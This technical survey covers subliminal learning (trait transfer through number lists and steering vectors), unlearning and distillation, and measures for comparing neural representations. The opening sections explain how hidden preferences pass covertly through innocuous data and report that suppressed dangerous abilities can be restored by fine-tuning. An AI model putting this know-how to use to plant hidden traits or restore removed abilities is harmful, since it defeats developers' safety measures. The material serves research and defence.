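Schrodi and colleagues found evidence against this explanation. Students still acquired the preference when trained only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal. The researchers traced the effect to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. For example, a teacher that prefers owls might continue a list with 384 where one that prefers cats would write 391. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that excluding these tokens from the training loss eliminated the effect. This shows where the signal is in the data, but not why it makes a student prefer owls.

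Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation in terms of activations. A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They propose that the owl prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector itself. To test this, they calculated two average changes in the residual stream:

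v_teacher = mean over x of [h_base(owl prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = mean over x of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)]

The vector v_teacher is the effect of the prompt, and v_student is the effect of fine-tuning. The two vectors became more similar during training. When Blank and colleagues removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote its lists, the students acquired almost none of the preference. When they used v_teacher in place of the prompt, the preference still passed to the students. In a trained student, undoing the change along v_student removed more than half of the preference.

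The vector also predicted which traits would pass from teacher to student. Among 16 animals, students generally learned to favour the ones that a steering vector could make the original model favour. They did not learn to favour any of the four animals for which steering had no effect.

This account explains why the base model matters. Adding a vector for "owl" makes a model talk about owls and also shifts the probabilities of numbers in ways specific to that model. A student with the same base model can reproduce those shifts by learning the same vector. In another model, the vector that would produce them may have nothing to do with owls. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen generated under the same traits.

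### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues questioned how general the effect is. They fine-tuned students with LoRA adapters, which make low-rank changes to weight matrices. Transfer was weak at low ranks, strongest at medium ranks and weak again at high ranks. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. With full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training.

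The transfer also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students on lists from a teacher prompted to love wolves. They used either Qwen's default prompt, which calls the model Qwen, or a version that calls it ChatGPT. The table shows how often the students mentioned wolves when asked about their favourite animal. The original model did so 8.9% of the time.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
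|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | Empty | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

One student named wolves 97.9% of the time under one prompt but only 0.9% under the other. The rates in the third row barely change with rank, so they probably reflect the ChatGPT prompt itself more than the training.

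For the cat and eagle preferences, Nief and colleagues then switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, which restored most of the effect. Switching it on everywhere except that word produced very little of the effect. The student had learned to add the preference when it processed a word that appeared throughout training.

These results show that the effect is fragile in language models, but it is not merely an artifact of LoRA. The students in the digit experiments acquired the skill through ordinary training, without adapters. Hu and colleagues also produced the effect in language models without LoRA by training only the embedding matrix, even in Llama models that had shown little effect under the usual LoRA training.

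The inverted U may depend on the training settings. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) cites follow-up work by Feng in which the inverted U disappeared once each rank had a suitable learning rate and enough data. In the paper's own experiments at ranks of 128 and 256, adapters in only the first half of the layers transferred animal preferences better than adapters in every layer.

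Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. These results cannot settle the matter, because OpenAI does not disclose the service's training method, which may be LoRA.

A trait can be present in the data and still fail to transfer because the training method did not extract it. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to write a given set of lists. For Qwen2.5-7B, 18 of the 20 prompts they recovered named the right animal. The search also worked on lists from Llama models whose students had barely changed.

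### Related traits and images

Students do not always acquire their teacher's exact trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on the outputs of teachers with 30 different favourite colours, animals or cities. They measured the change in the log probability of every possible answer, so an answer that rose from 5% to 10% gained log 2, or 0.69. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Chance alone would produce this about 97% of the time, because each teacher's trait had 29 competitors, so the teacher's trait had an advantage. Gains were also larger for traits in the same group as the teacher's, such as similar colours.

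Zhao and Zhong used these measurements to compare the proposed explanations. In 12 sets of experiments with Qwen2.5, they steered the original model with the vector produced by each teacher's prompt. The effects of steering correlated with the actual transfer at 0.35 to 0.81, while the correlation for a measure based on entangled tokens never exceeded 0.29. This favours the steering-vector explanation, at least for the pattern of transfer between traits.

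Training on numbers can affect how a model processes images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts text and images. They trained students on up to 100,000 lists of numbers, then compared the students' activations for unrelated images with the original model's. In 53 of 56 students, the activations had moved towards those for images of the teacher's favourite thing. For animals and colours, the average shift was 5.4% of the distance between the activations for images of that thing and those for images of others in its category.

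The image generator Qwen-Image uses the same language model to encode prompts. When a student of a teacher that favoured cats served as the encoder, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Students whose teachers favoured particular colours or art styles had almost no effect on the generated images.

Often only the topic passed from teacher to student, without the teacher's attitude to it. Students of a teacher told to hate cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher told to love cats and 8% for the original model. The attitude did pass for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher had loved it, but only 3% if the teacher had hated it.

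Amjith and colleagues also calculated each student's average change in activations on text and added this vector to the original model's activations at every token. This alone reproduced the shift in image activations, at about twice the size. A vector learned from numbers can affect images because the same layers process both.

### Abilities that a fresh student leaves behind

A student can fail to acquire something that is still present in the teacher's weights. Developers sometimes try to make a model unlearn a dangerous ability by training it not to show that ability in its outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that a few steps of fine-tuning can bring the ability back, even after the model has been trained to imitate another that never encountered the unwanted information. Training the model to match those outputs hid the ability but did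 not remove it from the weights.

Lee and colleagues trained a student with random starting weights to imitate a model after unlearning. The student acquired the desired abilities but not the suppressed ones. They also developed a method called UNDO, which adds noise to a copy of the model's weights and then trains the copy to match the original's outputs. The copy keeps some of what the model had learned, so it should need less training than a student with random weights.

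These experiments show that starting weights can determine which abilities a student ends up with, even when it learns to match the same outputs. They are not evidence of an ability passing invisibly through outputs, because a student that starts from the teacher's weights already has the suppressed ability.

### Signals tied to one network

The probability that a photograph shows a 3 means the same thing whichever network calculates it, so a student of any design can learn from it. The three auxiliary outputs have no shared meaning, so they help a student classify digits only if its weights relate those outputs to digits the same way the teacher's do.

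The connections between numbers and animals seem similarly arbitrary. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animals without a teacher. They trained the models on random lists of numbers and left selected numbers out of the loss. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even those trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. These preliminary results suggest that models with the same architecture don't necessarily share these connections.

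A common starting point also makes such traits easier to find and remove. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one base model on different kinds of data from the same teacher, then looked for the direction in weight space that was most consistent across the updates. This direction corresponded to the teacher's favourite animal, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of task performance. They could compare the updates because every copy still used the base model's coordinates.

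Successful distillation alone therefore does not show that knowledge is independent of a particular network. A stronger test is to repeat the training with a student with a different origin and see what it still learns.

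## How are the internal representations of two networks compared?

To compare how two networks represent the same inputs, researchers run those inputs through both and record the activations at one layer of each. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. A given row belongs to the same photograph or sentence in both tables, but the columns don't correspond, because the networks can have different widths and their units can be in different orders.

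Researchers usually centre the tables first by subtracting each column's average. They can then compare the tables with a similarity measure, or use stitching to test whether one network can work with the other's activations.

Suppose that three inputs produce these activations, which are already centred:

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
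| 3 | (−1, −1) | (2, −2) |

Every coordinate differs, but B's points are just A's points rotated by 90 degrees and doubled.

### Five similarity measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower network has no directions left. One common score is the average of these correlations:

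ρ_i = max corr(Xw_i, Yv_i)

CCA = (1/p) Σ_i ρ_i

Here w_i and v_i are the two sets of weights and p is the width of the narrower network. CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear change, including rotation and unequal stretching.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts by comparing the inputs with one another inside each network. In the linear version, the dot products between all pairs of activation vectors form the tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and CKA is the cosine similarity between these tables:

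CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. In the example, the rows of K are (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Every entry of L is exactly four times as large, so CKA is 1. CKA ignores rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, but not unequal stretching.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also compares pairs of inputs. It calculates the distance between every pair in each network, then the correlation between the two lists of distances. A's distances are 1.41, 2.24 and 2.24, and B's are twice as large, so the correlation is 1. The same changes that leave CKA unaffected also leave this version unaffected. With a rank correlation, only the order of the distances affects the result. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA is equivalent to one form of RSA under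 certain conditions.

Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two tables remain after the best possible rotation or reflection R:

d = min_R ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖_*

The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For A and B, d is 4 + 16 − 16 = 4, because rotation cannot undo the doubling. Dividing each table by its norm first reduces the distance to 0 and makes the measure insensitive to uniform scaling as well.

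Mutual nearest neighbours uses even less of the geometry. For each of the n inputs, one lists its k nearest inputs in each network and calculates the share that the two lists have in common:

m = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Comparing each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks ignores any change that leaves the lists of neighbours the same. *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on how models forget during fine-tuning, describes a hybrid called CKNNA, which calculates centred kernel alignment (CKA) using only pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both networks.

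### Stretching one axis

Multiplying B's first coordinate by ten gives the points (0, 2), (−20, 0) and (20, −2). The table shows the value of each measure for A and B before and after this change. A perfect match is 0 for the Procrustes distance and 1 for the other measures.

| Measure | Before stretching | After stretching |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.80 |
| RSA, ordinary correlation | 1 | 0.51 |
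| Procrustes distance, tables scaled to norm 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 1 | 1 or 0.67 |

Inputs 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours in both A and B. Input 3 is closer to input 1 in the stretched B but equally far from inputs 1 and 2 in A, so the neighbour score depends on how one breaks that tie.

CCA's perfect score means little here, because any two networks would score 1 as long as neither places the three points on a line. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves this more generally. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure that is unaffected by all invertible linear changes cannot distinguish between full-rank representations. Many convolutional layers have more units than their training set has images.

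### Which measure finds the matching layer?

A measure of similarity can reasonably ignore stretching, since the next layer can compensate for it. But Kornblith and colleagues point out that training is sensitive to scale, and that networks with different starting weights learn representations that vary most along similar directions. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score to networks that match only in these directions as to networks that match only in directions with very little variation.

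One study tested measures of similarity on ten convolutional networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, it checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while the versions of CCA did so only 1.4% to 15.1% of the time. On transformers, all the measures did better than chance and one version of CCA was among the best, so CKA's advantage depends on the architecture.

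Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated the test with other image classifiers. CKA identified 96.1% of the layers in a ResNet-18 but only 34.8% in a small vision transformer. Procrustes distance identified 19.2% and 18.3%. A weighted version of CCA identified 12.5% and 8.3%, the same as random guessing among the ResNet's eight layers and the transformer's twelve.

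The test assumes that layers at the same depth perform the same function. Even if they do, a measure can pass the test without capturing what the network uses. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, note that adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation lowers CKA, much as the unused third unit in the earlier example changed the angles between activation vectors. Shuffling an image's pixels does not change CKA, because it is a kind of rotation, but it destroys the spatial structure that a convolutional network relies on.

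Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, inserted a linear map into a trained network and trained only this map, with a penalty for high CKA between its input and output. Accuracy stayed essentially unchanged while CKA fell below 0.7, whereas stitched pairs of separately trained networks averaged about 0.9. There is no fixed value of CKA above which two layers work alike, and even unrelated representations can score well above zero.

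### How stitching works

Stitching tests whether one network can do its job with another network's activations. To stitch network A into network B, researchers proceed as follows:

1. Train both networks and freeze their weights.
2. Keep the early layers of A and the late layers of B.
3. Join them with a simple map T, usually affine. In image networks, T applies the same matrix at every position in the image.
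4. Train only T, so that the combined network gives the right answers on B's task.
5. Measure its accuracy on new inputs and compare it with B's own.

The combined network computes

h(x) = B_late(T(A_early(x)))

and its stitching penalty is its error rate minus B's. The map has to be simple, since a powerful one could learn the task itself. One can also choose which differences the test ignores by restricting T, for example to rotations or to reorderings of units.

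Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They replaced the early layers of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, with layers from two other networks, one also trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places. The unmodified AlexNet had an error rate of 43%.

| Last replaced layer | Error with ImageNet layers | Error with Places layers |
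|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% |

Without the map, the error was over 99%. With the map, the first two layers were nearly interchangeable, but the fifth depended more on the original task. Yosinski and colleagues found a similar pattern in their transfer experiments.

Bansal and colleagues stitched networks that differed only in their random starting weights and training samples. On CIFAR-10, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer, for architectures including ResNets and a vision transformer. They also stitched ImageNet networks trained without labels into an ordinary classifier, with a penalty of at most about 5 points. As a control, they stitched in the early layers of an untrained network, and the penalty was high, especially when they replaced many layers.

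Unlike the five similarity measures, stitching can show that one representation is better than another. Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, which made the second network more accurate. Layers from a wide network also improved a narrow one, but not the other way round.

Stitching and CKA can disagree. For one pair of CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with labels and the other without, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across the layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) proved that high kernel alignment (CKA without the centring) limits the extra error from stitching, provided the later layers cannot magnify small differences without limit. Their result does not imply that low alignment must cause a high error.

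### Why a successful stitch can mislead

A map trained on the task only has to make B give the right answer. Suppose B's late layers output "3" whenever the first coordinate is positive, and B's own activations for threes are close to (1, 5). A map that turns threes into (100, 0) would still get the right answer, but from activations unlike any that B has computed.

The first sign of this problem came from stitching layers at different depths. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, stitched all pairs of 16 small ResNets at every combination of blocks. Late layers could replace almost any earlier layer in the other network with high accuracy, although the researchers had expected each layer to fit only one or two nearby layers. One explanation is that a late layer still contains the information needed to name the class, which is all the task requires. Another is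 that the map gets the right output by feeding the receiving network unnatural activations. The researchers measured distances between activations to test this, but the results were inconclusive.

Balogh and Jelasity found stronger evidence by stitching layers within a single network. Any reasonable similarity measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance always did, but task-trained stitching did so for only 63.8% of the ResNet's layers and 24.2% of the vision transformer's. They also trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detectors completely separated stitched activations from normal ones, even when the stitched network was highly accurate.

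Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that networks can be stitched together even if they use different information. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. One network had learned to recognise only the shapes of digits and another only the colours. The colour network could replace the early layers of the shape network at every depth they tested, and the combination was more accurate than the shape network alone. This works because every 0 is on red, so a map that turns "red" into "round" gives the right answer.

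The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain coloured images with no digits and stitched it into one trained on grey digits. The combined network identified the class of each colour with 100% accuracy. They also replaced the sending network with ten clusters of random vectors, one per class, which worked as well as a real representation.

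Unlike in ordinary stitching, the map in these last two experiments was trained on a task that the receiving network had never learned. The experiment with coloured digits does not have this weakness. Together, the experiments show why a control with an untrained network is not enough. The control fails because an untrained sending network mixes up the classes and a simple map cannot separate them. But if the classes are already in separate clusters, the map can relabel them whatever they represent.

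### Direct matching

One remedy is to train the map without using the answers. In direct matching, T must reproduce the activations that B itself computes for the same input:

minimise E‖T(A_early(x)) − B_early(x)‖

Least squares finds a linear map without gradient training. If the map T must be a rotation, finding it is the Procrustes problem. The distance that remains after fitting is a measure of similarity. One can also run the combined network and measure its performance.

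Balogh and Jelasity found that, under direct matching, a layer was always most similar to itself. Between different ResNets, the distance remaining after direct matching identified 92.5% of corresponding layers, close to CKA's score, while the accuracy of the combined network identified 66.4%. Task-trained stitching identified 35.3%. Direct matching was much less reliable in the vision transformer, where distance identified 25.2% of corresponding layers and accuracy identified 11.9%.

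They also removed directions from a layer's activations and measured how much accuracy a linear probe lost when classifying the images. A good measure should give larger differences when the probe loses more accuracy. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the measured difference and the lost accuracy was 0.79 for functional direct matching and 0.57 for CKA. Across datasets, direct matching was usually the best measure or close to it.

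Direct matching wrongly treats every difference in activations as important, including differences that B's later layers ignore. Csiszárik and colleagues found that it worked well at many layers, but at others accuracy collapsed even though a task-trained map succeeded. When they started from the least-squares map and continued training on the task, performance improved while the match between the activations got worse.

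Direct matching can also fail to distinguish networks that use different information. If colour and shape always go together in the test images, the late layers of a network that uses colour and one that uses shape may both form one cluster per digit, and a simple map can align the clusters. Telling the networks apart then requires images in which colour and shape disagree.

### Invariance-aware stitching

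Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, generate such inputs automatically. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until A's activations at the chosen layer are almost the same as for the original image. They then train the map on the adjusted noise, using B's own responses to it as the target, and test the combined network on ordinary images.

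Suppose A recognises cats only by a coloured pixel added to every cat photograph. A noise image with that pixel produces "cat" activations in A, but B responds to it as noise. The map therefore learns to connect A's "cat" activations with B's response to noise, and the combined network fails on real cats. If A and B ignore the same differences between images, B responds to the noise image as it does to the original, and the map still works. The training targets must come from B, because the correct label would still be "cat" and training on it would not reveal the disagreement.

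In an experiment with coloured pixels like these, every version of ordinary stitching, including direct matching, showed high similarity between the networks' deep layers. With the adjusted images, their similarity fell to chance. Networks that differed only in their starting weights remained more similar than networks that relied on different cues. The method also revealed differences between ordinary classifiers and those trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered to cause mistakes), although the two kinds had appeared similar under ordinary stitching.

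The tests covered only image classifiers. Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that no independent measure of true functional similarity exists to check their scores against. They chose cases where most people would agree on which networks should differ, which is sensible but leaves open whether the scores are accurate in harder cases.

### Model Alignment Search

Stitching replaces B's entire activation vector, so the map needs only one usable vector for each answer. *Model Alignment Search* (MAS; Grant, 2025) instead exchanges part of the vector and tests the exchange in both directions. MAS learns a rotation for each network that moves the information relevant to behaviour into the first d coordinates.

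The main experiments use networks that read a series of tokens and then produce the same number of responses. Suppose network A has counted three tokens and network B five. The exchange works as follows:

1. Rotate A's activation vector h_A with Q_A, and B's vector h_B with Q_B.
2. Replace the first d coordinates of A's rotated vector with B's.
3. Rotate the result back and let A continue from it.
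4. Check whether A now produces five responses.

As a formula, A's new vector is

h_new = Q_A⁻¹[(I − D) Q_A h_A + D Q_B h_B]

where D keeps the first d coordinates and sets the rest to zero. (The rotations can also include a uniform scaling, and D can be adjusted if the networks have different widths.) Training uses exchanges from A to B, from B to A, and between different inputs to the same network. The exchanges within a network help to keep irrelevant information out of the first d coordinates. The final score is the accuracy in whichever direction works worst.

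Grant first compared pairs of GRUs, a type of recurrent network. MAS could exchange counts between GRUs with different starting weights, using as few as four dimensions. Stitching reached nearly perfect accuracy with a map of only rank 2. According to Grant, this is because a stitching map can use directions of the source vector that don't affect the source network's own behaviour, and doesn't have to reproduce the natural variation in the receiving network's vectors.

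The results conflicted most clearly in the comparison of a GRU with a transformer. Their hidden states had fairly high CKA and RSA similarity scores, but MAS could not reliably exchange counts between them. Earlier work had shown that transformers trained on this task recount the tokens at each step instead of storing a running total. A transformer's hidden vector can therefore correlate with the count even if the transformer doesn't use that vector to continue counting.

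RSA also gave a low score to the input embeddings of GRUs that differed only in their starting weights, even though MAS could exchange them. The score was low partly because RSA used a rank correlation, and it rose close to its maximum with an ordinary correlation.

MAS needs one rotation per network instead of a separate map for every ordered pair, so comparing 10 networks takes 10 matrices instead of 90. But most experiments used small networks on counting tasks, with only a few training runs for each kind. The exchanged coordinates may also still contain irrelevant information.

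### What the results can establish

These tools answer different questions, so a good score from one is not a substitute for a good score from another.

| Tool | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | The tables contain linearly related directions | Whether those directions are large or matter to either network |
| CKA, RSA, Procrustes | The inputs have a similar overall geometry | Whether the networks use that geometry |
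| Mutual nearest neighbours | The same inputs are close together | How the neighbourhoods are arranged, and what the networks do with them |
| Task-trained stitching | A simple map gives B enough information for the task | Whether A and B encode the same information |
| Direct matching | A simple map can predict B's activations on the tested inputs | Whether the match holds when correlated cues come apart |
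| Invariance-aware stitching | B also treats inputs that A cannot tell apart as alike | Whether the result extends beyond image classifiers |
| MAS | Exchanging part of the activations changes behaviour as predicted | Whether the exchanged part contains only relevant information |

Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-trained stitching useful for showing that two representations are incompatible, because it has so many ways to succeed that a failure is informative. But Csiszárik and colleagues found that training sometimes settles on a poor map when a better one exists, so the accuracy of a stitched network is only a lower bound on the best accuracy a map of that kind could achieve.

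## Do networks trained separately come to represent the world alike?

Most comparisons in the previous section involved networks trained on similar data. A broader claim is that networks trained on different data and for different purposes represent the world more alike as they improve, even if one learns from photographs and another from text. If this is true, part of what a network learns depends more on the world than on the network.

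### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that real objects cast on a wall. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it are like two shadows of one scene. A network trained on many photographs and one trained on many sentences might therefore both learn to model the scenes behind them.

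The hypothesis is about which inputs a network represents as similar, so two networks can fit it even if they use different coordinates. Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models that differed in architecture, training method and training data, which included computer-generated images. They ran 1,000 photographs of places through each model and calculated mutual nearest neighbours, the share of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. They also counted how many of 19 classification tasks each model could solve. Models that solved many tasks represented the photographs similarly, while weaker models varied more.

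To compare an image model with a language model, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions:

1. Run the pictures through the image model and the captions through the language model, recording the activations at every layer.
2. For each layer of one model and each layer of the other, calculate the same nearest-neighbour score.
3. Keep the highest score among all pairs of layers.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours matched those of the image models. But the highest score was 0.16, which means that even the closest pair of models shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is noise or a real disagreement. They also report that CKA, which compares similarities between all pairs of inputs, showed only a very weak trend, even between models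 of the same kind.

### Why networks might converge

The paper proposes three causes of this convergence. The first is that networks have to solve more tasks. A network that only has to tell cats from cars can use almost any difference between them, but fewer representations work if it also has to name breeds and judge distances. The second is capacity. If there is a best representation, large networks are more likely to get close to it, while small ones fall short in different ways. The third is a bias towards simple solutions. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to favour simple fits, and there are fewer of those. The experiments cannot separate these causes, because larger models have usually also trained on more data and can solve more tasks.

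Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. Consider a contrastive learner, which is a network trained to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs chosen at random. Under their assumptions, the best such network f satisfies

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information. If two scenes each make up 1% of observations and 0.1% of pairs contain both, they occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, and the logarithm is 2.3. Now suppose every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and that either is enough to identify the event. Images then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so the image network and the text network end up with the same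 dot products. They can still differ by a rotation.

Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and no picture fully conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". By this argument, alignment should improve when captions contain more information, and longer captions did increase the scores.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (May 2026) also objects that co-occurrences among billions of items may not fit into vectors of a few thousand numbers, and that it is unclear how far a result about contrastive learners applies to ordinary language models.

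### Similarity by chance

A score of 0.16 means little unless we know what unrelated networks would score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calculated this baseline for two kinds of measure.

For mutual nearest neighbours, suppose two networks choose each input's k nearest neighbours independently from the other n − 1 inputs. Each of the first network's k choices then has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among the second network's choices. The expected number of shared neighbours is k²/(n − 1), and dividing by k gives the expected score:

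E[m] = k / (n − 1)

For k = 10 and n = 1,001, this is 0.01. The baseline for the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures is almost the same, so a score of 0.16 is about 16 times the chance score for a single pair of layers. The formula does not depend on the widths of the networks.

For CKA, width matters a great deal. If two layers contain independent random numbers with variance 1, the expected sum of the squared covariances between their units is

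E‖C‖² = d_A d_B / (n − 1)

where d_A and d_B are the layers' widths. Each covariance is close to zero, but there are so many of them that the sum is not. After CKA's normalisation, two random layers of equal width d score roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096. Gröger and colleagues proved that width also inflates the score of networks that really are similar. In their example, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the true similarity is.

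Depth adds a second bias, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be well above the average. The expected maximum over M pairs is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures its spread and C is a constant. Since more capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, their scores could rise together even if their representations had nothing in common.

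### The shuffling correction

Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by measuring chance directly:

1. Calculate the highest score among all pairs of layers, as before.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture is paired with a random caption. Use the same shuffled order for every layer of the language model.
3. Calculate the highest score again.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the threshold c that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
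5. Rescale the original score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1:

s_cal = max((s − c) / (1 − c), 0)

Shuffling only breaks the link between each picture and its caption. The activation vectors, their widths and the number of layers stay the same. If the original CKA score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.20.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models from the original study's families. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' ability to predict text.

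| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. Most of the rise in global similarity with capability disappeared, while the rise in shared neighbours hardly changed. Comparisons between language models and video models showed the same pattern.

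Even on the global measures, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance, but capable models were no longer clearly more similar than weak ones.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student. It states that networks converge on the same local neighbourhoods, meaning that they place the same inputs near each other. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since two networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours, but networks can share neighbours without sharing that geometry.

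They also argue that the models do not agree on how far away the neighbours are. To test this, they used a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs as similar. Most pairs of models scored no better than chance. But the uncorrected scores were all near 1, which suggests that this version treated almost every input as unrelated to every other. It may therefore have been unlikely to detect agreement.

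### Which inputs are linked, and how far apart they are

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues challenged this local interpretation in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They point out that the nearest-neighbour measure differs from CKA in two ways. It is local rather than global, and it depends only on which inputs are close, not on the numerical similarities between them. Either difference could explain the contrast between the two measures.

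To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. One can build it by going through all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and linking each pair not already connected through other links. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these that appear in both networks' trees.

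Suppose one network places four inputs on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 7, and another places the same inputs at 0, 1, 50 and 52. Both trees link the first input to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the fourth, so the score is a perfect 1 even though the middle gap is about 12 times as wide in the second network.

You et al. tested 204 pairs of models with the same 1,024 pictures and captions and the same shuffling correction. Every pair shared more links than chance would predict, and the overlap generally increased with the models' capability.

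They then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely the networks agree about its length:

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

where D_A and D_B are the two distances, each divided by a typical large distance in its own network. The constant τ sets the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01. They weighted shared nearest neighbours in the same way.

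| Tolerance τ | Nearest-neighbour score retained | Spanning-tree score retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

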